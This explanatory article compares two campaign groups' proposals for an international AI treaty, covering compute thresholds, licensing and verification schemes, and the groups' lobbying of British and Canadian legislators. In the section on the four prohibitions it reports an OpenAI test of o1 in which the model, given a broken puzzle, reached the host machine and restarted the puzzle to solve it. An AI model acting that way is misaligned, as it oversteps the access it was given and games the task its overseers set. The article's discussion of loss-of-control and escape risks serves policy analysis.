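# A Narrow Path and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty: two campaign groups' plans for an international AI treaty

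## The two groups, their backers and the idea of an AI treaty

Two campaign groups published proposals for an international treaty on artificial intelligence in late 2024. ControlAI, which began campaigning in Britain, published *A Narrow Path*, and the Existential Risk Observatory, from the Netherlands, published the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. ControlAI wants states to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, for at least 20 years. The Observatory would let development continue until public testing institutes judge the risk unacceptable, at which point member states would have to halt it.

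Both groups start from a fear of loss of control, the field's term for a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. ControlAI says on its web page *Superintelligent AI* that no method exists to contain a superintelligent system, that one could arrive before 2030, and that building one anywhere could cause human extinction. The Observatory's researchers are more guarded. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) write that experts disagree about how likely or how near such scenarios are, and that some think they could end in extinction.

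### Why a treaty, and why it would count computation

A single country could outlaw superintelligence at home, but researchers think that would not be enough. Scholefield and colleagues give three reasons, drawn from earlier work by Robert Trager and others. First, the supply chain for AI chips runs through many countries, so a government that wants to check who is training what will probably need their help. Second, a country with a perfect ban would still suffer if a system escaped control elsewhere. Third, states that compete over AI have a reason to neglect safety, because each fears that a rival will press on while it slows down. This third reason makes the strongest case for a treaty, since only a mutual promise addresses it, but it also makes a treaty hard to reach.

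The groups don't trust companies to restrain themselves either. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) criticised the voluntary safety policies that AI developers had begun to publish, mainly over the burden of proof. Under those policies, a developer could carry on until somebody showed that its model was dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries have to show beforehand that their products are safe. The policies also let a company drop its promises if it judged that a competitor was creating too much risk.

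A treaty needs something that inspectors can measure, and nobody can measure "superintelligence" before it exists. Most drafters have therefore settled on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more damage. Scholefield and colleagues therefore describe a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

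The other attraction is that computing power can be monitored and restricted in ways that software and ideas can't. Training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. Inspectors can find a large data centre, and states can refuse to sell chips to a country or company that breaks the rules. Inspectors can also calculate an upper limit on the operations performed from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run.

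For most language models a simple approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024:

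6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is somewhat below the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act classes models as having "systemic risk", and far below the 10²⁶ FLOP at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report to the government.

The measure has known weaknesses. Scaling laws are observed patterns that may not continue to hold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models every year. Drafters try to address this by providing for revisions, but they differ on how often to make them. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for a yearly meeting of member states in Geneva and another for a review every couple of months. They also report disagreement over whether to count only the computation used in the original training run or to include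 what is used to refine the model later and to run it.

### ControlAI and the Existential Risk Observatory

Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI. The group grew out of Conjecture, a London AI safety company. *Taking control* lists both organisations as Miotti's affiliations, and a Senate of Canada committee record lists Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture, as ControlAI's United States director. According to ControlAI's *About Us* page, the group is a non-profit company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a kind of non-profit that American law allows to lobby.

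ControlAI has fewer than 15 staff, including one each in Canada and Germany, according to Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). It writes to every legislator, briefs those who agree to meet and then asks them for a public commitment. By August 2026 it had, by its own count, briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries. It also drafts legislation, pays attention to journalists and video makers, and gives the public tools for writing to their representatives. People used these tools to send more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers in the period the impact report covers.

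It is mostly unclear who funds ControlAI. Neither the *About Us* page nor Miotti's published summary of the impact report names a funder. Organisations that lobby Germany's parliament must declare their income, and in the lobby register of the Bundestag (2026) ControlAI, listed under a Washington address, declares donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025. A single donor, Secure Future Research, gave an amount in the same range, with no conditions on its use. That could not pay a staff of this size for a year, so most of the group's money must come by some other route, perhaps through the British company.

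The Existential Risk Observatory is a Dutch non-profit directed by Otto Barten. It says it aims to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, by informing public debate. Barten has done much of this through articles in the American magazine TIME. The articles, listed on TIME's *Otto Barten* page, show how the Observatory's proposal developed. In July 2023 he called a pause in AI development humanity's best bet, and in May 2024 he explained how governments might impose one. On 15 November 2024, ten days after Donald Trump's election victory, he presented the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which made the pause conditional, and urged the president-elect to embrace it. The fuller, academic version is a 2025 paper by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, two of whom work at the Observatory.

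### The drafts of 2023

Both groups had earlier work to build on. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil, then also at ControlAI, wrote a model treaty centred on a worldwide ban on training AI models above a compute cap, which Scholefield and colleagues give as 10²¹ FLOP. The draft also committed states to preparing joint emergency plans and negotiating the creation of an agency to enforce the cap.

The pair described such an agency in detail in *Taking control*, which they wrote for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that autumn. They called it the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI across all tasks). Miotti and Wasil proposed three zones, based on the computation used to train a model. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, which they put at about the level of ChatGPT, only the consortium could train models. In a band below that, companies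 would need to prove to a regulator that their models were safe. Smaller models would stay unrestricted. The consortium would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, and would build more powerful systems only once its researchers and world leaders had convincing evidence that it could do so safely. Governments would also hold regular drills to find out how long it takes to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use.

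Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation had a similar structure but different compute thresholds. A joint laboratory would have sole charge of models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could train models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Bilge's draft was stricter on this point than Miotti and Wasil's proposal, which left their consortium free to move on to larger systems.

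The example model from above shows how tight these limits were.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What applies above it | A model of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's model treaty | 10²¹ | Ban | 6,300 times over |
| Bilge's treaty, lower line | 10²³ | Joint laboratory only | 63 times over |
| MAGIC | 10²⁴ | Consortium only | 6.3 times over |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra legal duties | Under, at 63% |
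| Bilge's treaty, upper line | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | Under, at 25% |
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | Reporting | Under, at 6% |

All three drafts would have barred a private company from training a model that Meta released for free the following year. The governments that had legislated by then set thresholds ten to a hundred thousand times higher than the drafters' lowest limits, with much milder consequences for crossing them. The gap is partly because lawmakers in Brussels and Washington wanted to monitor the largest models, while the treaty drafters wanted a margin of safety below anything that might turn out to be dangerous.

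Bilge is also the clearest personal link between the two plans of 2024. Bilge became a policy researcher at ControlAI and wrote *A Narrow Path* with Miotti, Dave Kasten and James Newport. In their paper, the Observatory's researchers thank Bilge for advice. The two plans come from a fairly small circle of people who read and comment on each other's drafts, so the fact that both regulate by training compute is weak evidence that the choice is right.

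### What the parliamentarians signed

ControlAI began approaching British legislators in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that scores of them had joined its call for regulation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed count. By 5 May 2026 there were 125 signatories, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between Commons and Lords, and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Nearly half of the politicians ControlAI briefed who had not already backed the campaign went on to sign. Both writers belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest, but the number of signatories is easy to check because ControlAI publishes their names. They include Viscount Camrose, a former minister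 for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

The text these people signed is short. The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, for instance in medicine, and declares that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Its only demand is that Britain keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Signing it therefore means accepting that superintelligence is a security threat and asking for a domestic law, but not endorsing a ban, a treaty or a 20-year term.

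The campaign's supporters can want quite different things. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean formal recognition of the threat from AI, with guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. Her goals differ considerably from those of *A Narrow Path*.

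The Canadian campaign, which had won its first group of backers by June 2026, goes much further. In the Canadian version of the *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI asks legislators to agree that their government should negotiate with other countries to ban building superintelligence, on the principle of "trust but verify". This is the central idea of *A Narrow Path*, without its institutions or timetable. The published list of supporters has 13 entries, including the former Liberal ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson and several Conservatives. Martin Champoux's entry is on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, which presumably explains why ControlAI counts more than 30 Canadian supporters. A German version of the statement is at an earlier stage, and its text still names Canada as the country that should negotiate.

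The demands in Britain have since become stronger. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of the original signatories, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime, restrict the work that leads up to it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It defines superintelligence by power over people rather than by general intelligence, and covers systems that endanger national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome's *Britain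 should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill might not bring about an international agreement on its own.

Three days after the bill's introduction, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in its support. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, once head of the civil service, and that they also asked Burnham to pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. This letter is the better gauge of British support for the treaty idea. Because only MPs and peers signed it, it should be compared with the 93 members at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, leaving out signatories from the devolved legislatures. By that measure support has held up surprisingly well, though the two lists may not contain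 the same people.

The campaign lacks support from ministers. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. The gap reflects ControlAI's choice to focus on backbenchers and peers, but ministers control the parliamentary timetable, and bills like Sobel's very rarely become law without their help. The government replied to the September letter that the bill was not the right approach.

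## ControlAI's plan: no superintelligence for 20 years

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* on 7 October 2024. *A Narrow Path* assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It proposes a response meant to remove the danger for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, without one country imposing its will on the rest. ControlAI wrote the plan because it knew of no other that tried to do all of this.

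A Narrow Path has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately adopt measures to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In Phase 1, Stability, countries create international institutions so that rivalry doesn't undo those measures. Phase 2, Flourishing, is a research programme for powerful AI that people can control.

### The argument for a ban

Miotti explained the reasoning in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Several companies openly aim to build superintelligence, but nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, let alone restrain one that is smarter than its makers. *A Narrow Path* estimates that superintelligence could arrive in three to 15 years. Miotti doesn't think the exact figure matters much, since even 15 years is a short time for governments. Even if one company or country learned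 to control such a system, a rival could still release one without the safeguards. A government that wants to stop other states can persuade them or force them, and because forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war, Miotti concludes that countries should try agreement first.

That is a good argument for attempting a treaty if one accepts the premise, but ControlAI did less to support the premise. On LessWrong, the discussion forum where ControlAI posted its summary of *A Narrow Path*, one reader checked four claims in the introduction and judged that the sources backed two of them. The footnote for the claim that people can build AI to rival humanity cited a magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, though the reader thought the claim was probably true anyway. Another commenter disputed one of the two claims the reader had judged to be supported, because its sources described what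 their writers expected or thought possible, not a certainty.

The 20-year figure is a design target. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that having a number let the drafters ask whether they expected the whole package to hold for that long, rather than whether each measure would help a little. Miotti also allowed for the time governments need to build institutions, and for the fact that such projects often overrun. Other AI development would continue in the meantime, and Miotti expects it to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

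The interviewer objected that controlling what everyone on earth may build sounds authoritarian. Miotti answered that people are already forbidden to build nuclear bombs in their back gardens, and few object. Miotti also argued that delay makes control more intrusive. While dangerous models need large data centres, inspectors can watch a small number of sites, but once such models have spread to every home, only far heavier surveillance could contain them. This argument gives even people who fear surveillance a reason to act early, but only while dangerous models still need large data centres.

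### Phase 0: four prohibitions

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relied mainly on a compute cap. In 2024 Miotti still considered training compute the best available proxy for a model's power, but no longer thought it was enough. Progress in algorithms weakens any fixed threshold, and OpenAI's then-new o1 model improved its answers by using more inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training. The plan therefore adds four prohibitions that apply to models of any size. ControlAI later restated them for legislators in a short brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*.

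The ban on superintelligence covers the direct route to disaster, in which a company deliberately builds such a system. ControlAI sets the limit lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests. According to the brief, AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks", so a model slightly better than people at most things would already be illegal. Miotti worries about AI at this level because a machine as competent as a person could do AI research, and do it much faster.

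The ban on AIs improving AIs protects all the other limits. If a permitted model can help build a stronger one, which then helps build one stronger still, the process can pass any limit faster than people can follow. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement or, in its extreme form, an intelligence explosion.

A Narrow Path would ban AI systems that can leave their environment, because a restriction is useless if the system can get out of the place where it applies. Miotti gave the Future of Life Institute an example from OpenAI's tests of o1. OpenAI had given the model a computer security puzzle that could not be solved as intended because it was broken. The model gained access to the machine that hosted the puzzle, started a new copy of the puzzle and solved that instead. It crossed a boundary that the testers had expected to hold, though it never left the server.

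Companies have their own reasons to prevent such escapes, but they also have a reason to give models wide access, because a model that can reach a customer's e-mail and accounts is more useful. Miotti would therefore make developers prove that a system cannot break out. In the brief, ControlAI would also let the regulator forbid access to outside networks that the developer has authorised, if the regulator considers it unsafe. Read strictly, this could cover many ordinary AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users online, so much would depend on the regulator's judgement.

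Finally, the plan forbids "unbounded" systems, whose abilities the developer cannot limit in advance. An engineer can calculate how many cars a bridge will hold before building it, but AI developers sometimes discover what a model can do a year after they finish testing it. For each ability that worries the regulator, the developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk stays below a set level.

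This is easy for a program that looks for cancer in medical images, or for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Miotti thinks it is possible for general models too. A developer might show, for instance, that a model had no chemistry in its training data and could not have worked it out from other material. That would be very hard to show for a model trained on much of the internet, so in practice this clause could be the strictest of the four.

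One rule in the American version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* also needs rewording. It bars anyone from developing or deploying a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, permits only systems that nobody can show to be safe.

### "Found systems"

The clause on AIs improving AIs drew the sharpest criticism. A commenter on ControlAI's LessWrong summary of *A Narrow Path* was open to a plan with the other three prohibitions but would have dropped this one. They thought it guarded against few additional dangers, and that any version strict enough to matter would be too unpopular for a government to adopt.

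ControlAI replied that the clause covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not code written by people, so most software would be unaffected. A commenter then asked whether ChatGPT was also a found system. Its developers found its parameters by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's errors, rather than writing them by hand. If so, the definition would cover nearly all useful AI, and the clause would still be a heavy burden.

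The commenter was right about the definition. In the podcast, Miotti uses ChatGPT as an example of a found system. The definition excludes ordinary software but few AI systems. However, the clause bans only using one found system to improve another, so a lawyer could keep using ChatGPT, while an engineer at OpenAI might not be allowed to.

It is unclear how much that engineer could do. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the clause should stop GPT-4 from helping "considerably" with the development of GPT-5, but should not stop an AI company from using AI to transcribe its meetings, or a chipmaker from using AI to design chips. The exemption for chips is odd, because faster chips also speed up AI development. Miotti saw a spectrum between these cases. He said companies would adopt protocols and warn their staff, and courts would settle the hard cases.

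In 2024 the hard cases were mostly engineers who used a model to write code faster. Since then, AI companies have begun to automate their research as a whole. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) treats this as a leading way people might lose control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) quotes a policy framework that describes "early signs of recursive self-improvement in today's systems".

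AI now does a large share of the research, so the clause would slow companies far more than it would have when ControlAI wrote it. If AI makes a company's research three times as fast, a year's progress would take three years without it. That two-year delay is the main drawback for the company and the main benefit for ControlAI, and it grows with AI's share of the research. This greatly weakens the objection that the clause adds little protection, but strengthens the objection that no government would accept it.

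Enforcement has also become harder, because inspectors would have to establish whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code, and it is often unclear from the finished code. A strict reading would also stop researchers from using one model to make another safer, which would work against the law's aim of improving safety.

### Licences and penalties

The prohibitions apply to everyone, but only large projects need permission. ControlAI would turn the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, into independent national regulators. In the American version of the brief, ControlAI suggests a panel of commissioners from both parties, with the agency perhaps funded by fees from AI companies. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence, with the limits given in the brief.

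| Licence | Who needs it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Plan for reducing risks, with shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Track hardware and check who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build products on a licensed model | Show that changes to the model keep it within the rules |

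The training limit is the figure at which the EU's AI Act adds legal duties, but A Narrow Path requires developers to get permission before they start training. The limit is also 10,000 times the cap in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty. ControlAI made its proposal far easier for governments to accept by replacing a ban at a very low level with a licence at a much higher one, but the plan relies more on its prohibitions as a result.

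The compute licence has a limit in operations per second because it measures the speed of a data centre, not the size of a training run. Dividing one limit by the other shows how they fit together:

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁷ FLOP per second = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years

An unlicensed data centre just under the limit would have to run at full capacity for more than three years to train a model that needs a licence. Ten of them together could do it in under four months. Miotti expects slow links between distant sites to make this inefficient, but the customer checks would not apply to data centres of that size.

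The plan also caps each data centre's total computing power at what Miotti calls a pretty high limit. The cap is meant to give regulators a "breakout time", a nuclear arms control term for how long a violator would need to reach the forbidden result. A developer that cheated would first have to smuggle in more chips, and even then training would take years.

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the regulator would compare AI systems with remote workers, to catch models that get more ability out of less computation. A model that outperformed remote workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold. The safeguard is sensible because it measures what a model does. It is also demanding, and a government that adopted it in late 2026 would immediately have to decide which models already on sale exceed it.

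Cloud providers and developers must also be able to shut a model down. One LessWrong commenter on *A Narrow Path* worried that they would hesitate because a shutdown costs them money. The commenter proposed giving the regulator the power to shut models down and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. On reflection, the commenter thought ControlAI probably meant to rely on the companies only until controls built into chips are widespread.

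The regulator can penalise violations by stopping a training run or an entire project, permanently revoking a licence, having a team dismissed or prosecuting individuals. In extreme cases it can dissolve the company and auction its assets.

### One company's route through the system

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

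6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is six times the limit. The company applies for a training licence and submits a plan that explains how it will reduce the risks and shut the model down if they become unacceptable.

The company also needs a data centre to train the model. To finish in 100 days, it must average about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, roughly 70 times the speed at which a data centre needs a licence. It therefore rents from a licensed provider, which verifies the company's identity and tracks the hardware. During the run, the engineers may not hand substantial parts of the work to the company's previous model. If tests show that the new model can break out of its environment, the company must remove or contain that ability or abandon the model. If the model is better than people at general tasks, it is illegal even with a licence.

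Before release, the company presents its safety case. The regulator might ask it to show, for example, that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. If the company succeeds, it can release the model.

A software firm then seeks an application licence to build a note-taking program for hospitals on the model. Under the American version, it declares the program's purpose and sector. If the program closely resembles one that already has a licence and adds no significant new abilities, approval is automatic, though the firm still needs any permission the medical authorities require. A firm that trained the model further and made it more capable would face a proper review.

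A smaller developer might never have to apply for a license. For example, a model the size of Llama 3 70B falls below the training limit, so its developer would only have to obey the four prohibitions.

### Phase 1: the international bodies

National laws of this kind would not last long while states compete over AI. Miotti's first condition for stability is therefore non-proliferation, the principle behind nuclear arms control that a dangerous technology is safer when fewer actors have it. For sufficiently powerful models, this would rule out publishing the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a copy.

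An International AI Safety Commission would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. It would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each member has a licensing regime and enforces the prohibitions. Members could also monitor one another. Miotti cites the atomic agency, the ban on biological weapons and the widespread bans on human cloning as evidence that states can agree to forgo something valuable. Miotti acknowledges that AI agents, unlike nuclear weapons, act by themselves and can anticipate what their overseers will do, and would therefore treat such agents more like a foreign adversary.

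Members that broke the rules would face sanctions. Those that kept them would receive the results of GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, once GUARD had shown those results to be safe. GUARD would be a joint laboratory in the tradition of the MAGIC consortium of 2023. It would have the level of security that states use for military secrets, and could do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to do. This raises the question of whether any laboratory should have such an exemption. GUARD would aim to develop transformative AI, which could remake the economy and science, without building superintelligence. Miotti hopes that sharing the results would give countries a reason not to race on their own and would keep any one of them from taking all the gains.

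The interviewer asked why a country like Nigeria should believe in this reward, when much of what GUARD discovers could also serve as a weapon. Miotti conceded that a powerful successor to AlphaFold could help design new diseases as well as medicines, and said GUARD might therefore release some results only to governments or through special channels. This weakens the incentive considerably, because the most valuable discoveries are likely to be among the most dangerous, which GUARD would have most reason to withhold. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* wanted GUARD to sell shares and subscriptions like a company to win over the industry, but that would do little for a poor country that had to pay for access.

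Other critics have also found the incentives too weak. In June 2025 Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, held a policy sprint with ControlAI in which participants looked for faults in the plan. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, reviewed all six policies of Phase 0. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson found vague definitions, a weak technical basis for the rules on what AI systems may be able to do, unfairness in the licensing framework and too little incentive for states to join the treaty. Giftson proposed additions, including oversight of chips from the factory onwards and a moratorium on general AI, but did not think that even with these the plan could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

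This was a single entry in a short contest, but its complaint about definitions is consistent with the "found systems" exchange. The reviewer said Phase 0 lacked incentives, which makes sense because states would have to accept the prohibitions at the start, while GUARD and its benefits come only in Phase 1.

### Phase 2: a science of intelligence

The last phase is research. Miotti compares the present state of AI with the study of heat before thermometers, when people could feel that one pot of water was warmer than another but couldn't say by how much. AI tests mostly rank models against each other, and developers soon train their models to do well on them. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that governments should instead give AI systems and people the same real work and compare the results, to find out, for example, whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job. With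 enough measurements like this, scientists might build a theory that predicts a model's abilities before anyone trains it. Regulators could then work out where superintelligence begins and stop development at a safe distance from it.

The theory would also let developers design AI that is safe from the outset. They would write an exact specification of what a system may and may not do, then prove mathematically that it complies. Engineers already do this for some military and nuclear software, at great expense. Miotti would start with proofs for the most important components, under stated assumptions such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection. Narrow AI systems that prove theorems could help.

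The interviewer doubted that science usually proceeds in this order, since engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of them. Miotti replied that people can learn from an exploding factory but not from a disaster that kills everyone. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb at least had a theory that let them calculate whether it would ignite the atmosphere. This is a good reason to want the theory first, but it does not show that 20 years is enough to find one. Miotti agreed with the interviewer that, in principle, the ban should last until people learn how to understand and control superintelligence.

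## The Observatory's plan: a halt when the risk becomes unacceptable

Otto Barten made the Existential Risk Observatory's case for a conditional treaty in TIME in November 2024, and Scholefield and colleagues worked out the provisions in March 2025. Barten had been a sustainable energy engineer and a data scientist before co-founding the Observatory in 2021, according to the London Futurists podcast, which interviewed him about the treaty.

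### Why agree before the danger is clear

Barten doubts that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, will make superhuman AI safe. Alignment research has moved more slowly than AI, and philosophers don't agree on which values a superintelligence should have. Even if researchers solved both problems, one friendly AI would not necessarily stop somebody else's unfriendly one. This last point best justifies an agreement between states, because it would hold even if the technical work succeeded completely.

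The activist group PauseAI has proposed a treaty that would pause AI development worldwide. Barten wrote that many people find this politically unpalatable, because human-level AI may still be far off and the technology can do a lot of good in the meantime. He quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared the debate about extinction to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.

But Barten didn't think governments could safely wait for a clear warning. The transformer, a design from 2017, made today's language models possible. After another breakthrough like it, a few months of training might be enough to reach human-level AI. States can't negotiate a treaty that quickly, so they would need to have one ready. A sceptic like LeCun would also give up little by accepting such a treaty, because he would expect the conditions for a halt never to arise.

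Barten took the idea from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023), which Science published in May 2024. The paper proposed policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Until governments had finished writing regulations, it asked AI companies to make "if-then commitments", promises to take specific safety measures if they find specific dangerous abilities in their models. Barten's treaty applies the same logic to states, but requires a halt instead of safety measures.

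Companies have since adopted the weaker version. If-then commitments are now a key part of their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). For example, a developer might promise to add security, restrictions on use and real-time monitoring if its model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. The company sets both the condition and the response, and can change either.

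Barten hoped that Donald Trump's incoming government could get China and other countries to accept the treaty, and listed people close to Trump who recognised AI's dangers. An online reader objected that Trump's circle mostly wanted the United States to build human-level AI before China did, which is nearly the opposite of Barten's proposal. The Observatory largely agreed, but replied that people often start to worry about the risks only after they grasp how powerful AI could become. It admitted that a politician who grasps this may also decide to race.

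### From a magazine article to a set of rules

The TIME article briefly described a treaty that the United States, China and preferably other countries would sign. AI safety institutes would decide when AI had come too close to loss of control, and each country would then halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders. When one of the people behind *A Narrow Path* asked online for draft treaty language, the Observatory replied that it was working on a paper. The paper lists provisions but doesn't put them into legal language.

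The paper's first addition is a compute threshold, above which a developer comes under the treaty. The institutes would set the threshold, decide how to count computation, and revise the figure as algorithms improve, and they could add other measures. Scholefield and colleagues don't propose a level. Earlier drafters and legislators chose limits anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the treaty could cover hundreds of developers or only a handful. The treaty would ideally apply to military and government models as well as commercial ones.

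Developers above the threshold would have to let public testers examine a model while it is still in training, at intervals the institute approves. The testers would get more access than customers have. At the fullest level, they could inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and train it further to find out whether it has hidden abilities. The institute could also demand a safety case.

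The paper also allows a halt on more grounds than Barten's article, which was about loss of control. An institute could object to a model because of other malfunctions or because criminals could misuse it. A model that helps people make weapons might therefore trigger a halt while its developer still fully controls it. This could easily happen before a halt over loss of control, because a model can be useful to a terrorist long before it can escape its developer.

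Accredited private firms would audit the developers themselves. They would check information security, because a thief who steals a model can remove its safety filters. They would also check how the company manages risk, including its "safety culture", a concept from nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency assesses this at nuclear sites by reading documents and asking staff how they think about safety. Scholefield and colleagues think private firms are suitable because these audits need less access to secrets than model testing does, and because other dangerous industries already have such audits.

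Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each uses, so authorities can find large undeclared training runs.

Barten had written in TIME that signatories would have an interest in verifying each other's compliance, and an online reader asked, "How, exactly?" The paper lists four methods of verification, ranked by feasibility.

| Method, most feasible first | How it works |
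|---|---|
| Customs and financial intelligence | Trace shipments and sales of AI chips |
| Remote sensing | Find data centres by satellite, infrared imaging and power use |
| Inspections | Visit sites routinely, or at a member's request when it suspects cheating |
| Hardware | Build devices into chips that report their location or detect forbidden use |

The chip devices need more research, and countries might have to replace or refit the chips they already have. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body carry out inspections, since states would be less suspicious of its staff than of a rival's.

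If an institute finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state must make sure that the developer pauses. The provisions don't specify how a pause would end. They are also ambiguous about what happens when an institute can't decide. According to one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a developer must stop if they are undecided. The next sentence requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, so an undecided institute would have to let the developer continue. If the tests are poor, institutes will be undecided in most of the hard cases, so a negotiator would need to settle the wording first.

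Governments could adopt some of the measures before a treaty exists, including the company audits and the customer checks. Scholefield and colleagues add a duty to report incidents in which AI causes harm. They concede that people may respond only after harm has occurred, and hope that a record of incidents will build support for the treaty.

### The 0.002% limit

Barten did suggest a number for the acceptable risk. Laboratories could keep developing general AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of their model was below, "say, 0.002% per year" (1 in 50,000), which he described as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors.

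The paper gives no limit for AI, but cites as an example the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that a reactor have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. That is 0.01%, five times Barten's figure, but for a much milder event. Core damage means the fuel has overheated and begun to break down. The containment building can still keep most of the radioactive material inside, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Barten fears that loss of control could end in human extinction. With a world population of about 8 billion, a risk of 0.002% a year would then amount to an average of 160,000 deaths a year for every model, which no regulator would accept from a reactor.

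The limit is also per model and per year, so the total risk grows with both. If each model has an annual risk *p*, and the models fail independently, the chance of at least one loss of control is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(models × years)

For one model over 20 years, the period ControlAI chose for its ban, this gives 1 − 0.99998²⁰, or about 0.04%. For 50 models over the same period, it gives 1 − 0.99998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%.

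| Annual limit per model | One model, 20 years | 50 independent models, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% (Barten) | 0.04% | 2% |
| 0.01% (US goal for reactor core damage) | 0.2% | 9.5% |

Real models aren't independent. Developers use similar methods and data, so a flaw in one model is likely to be in others too, and the models would tend to fail together. That lowers the chance of at least one failure, towards 0.04% if either all 50 models failed or none did. A regulator who wanted the 50 models together to be as safe as Barten's single one, without relying on this effect, would have to set the limit for each model at 0.00004% a year, or 1 in 2.5 million.

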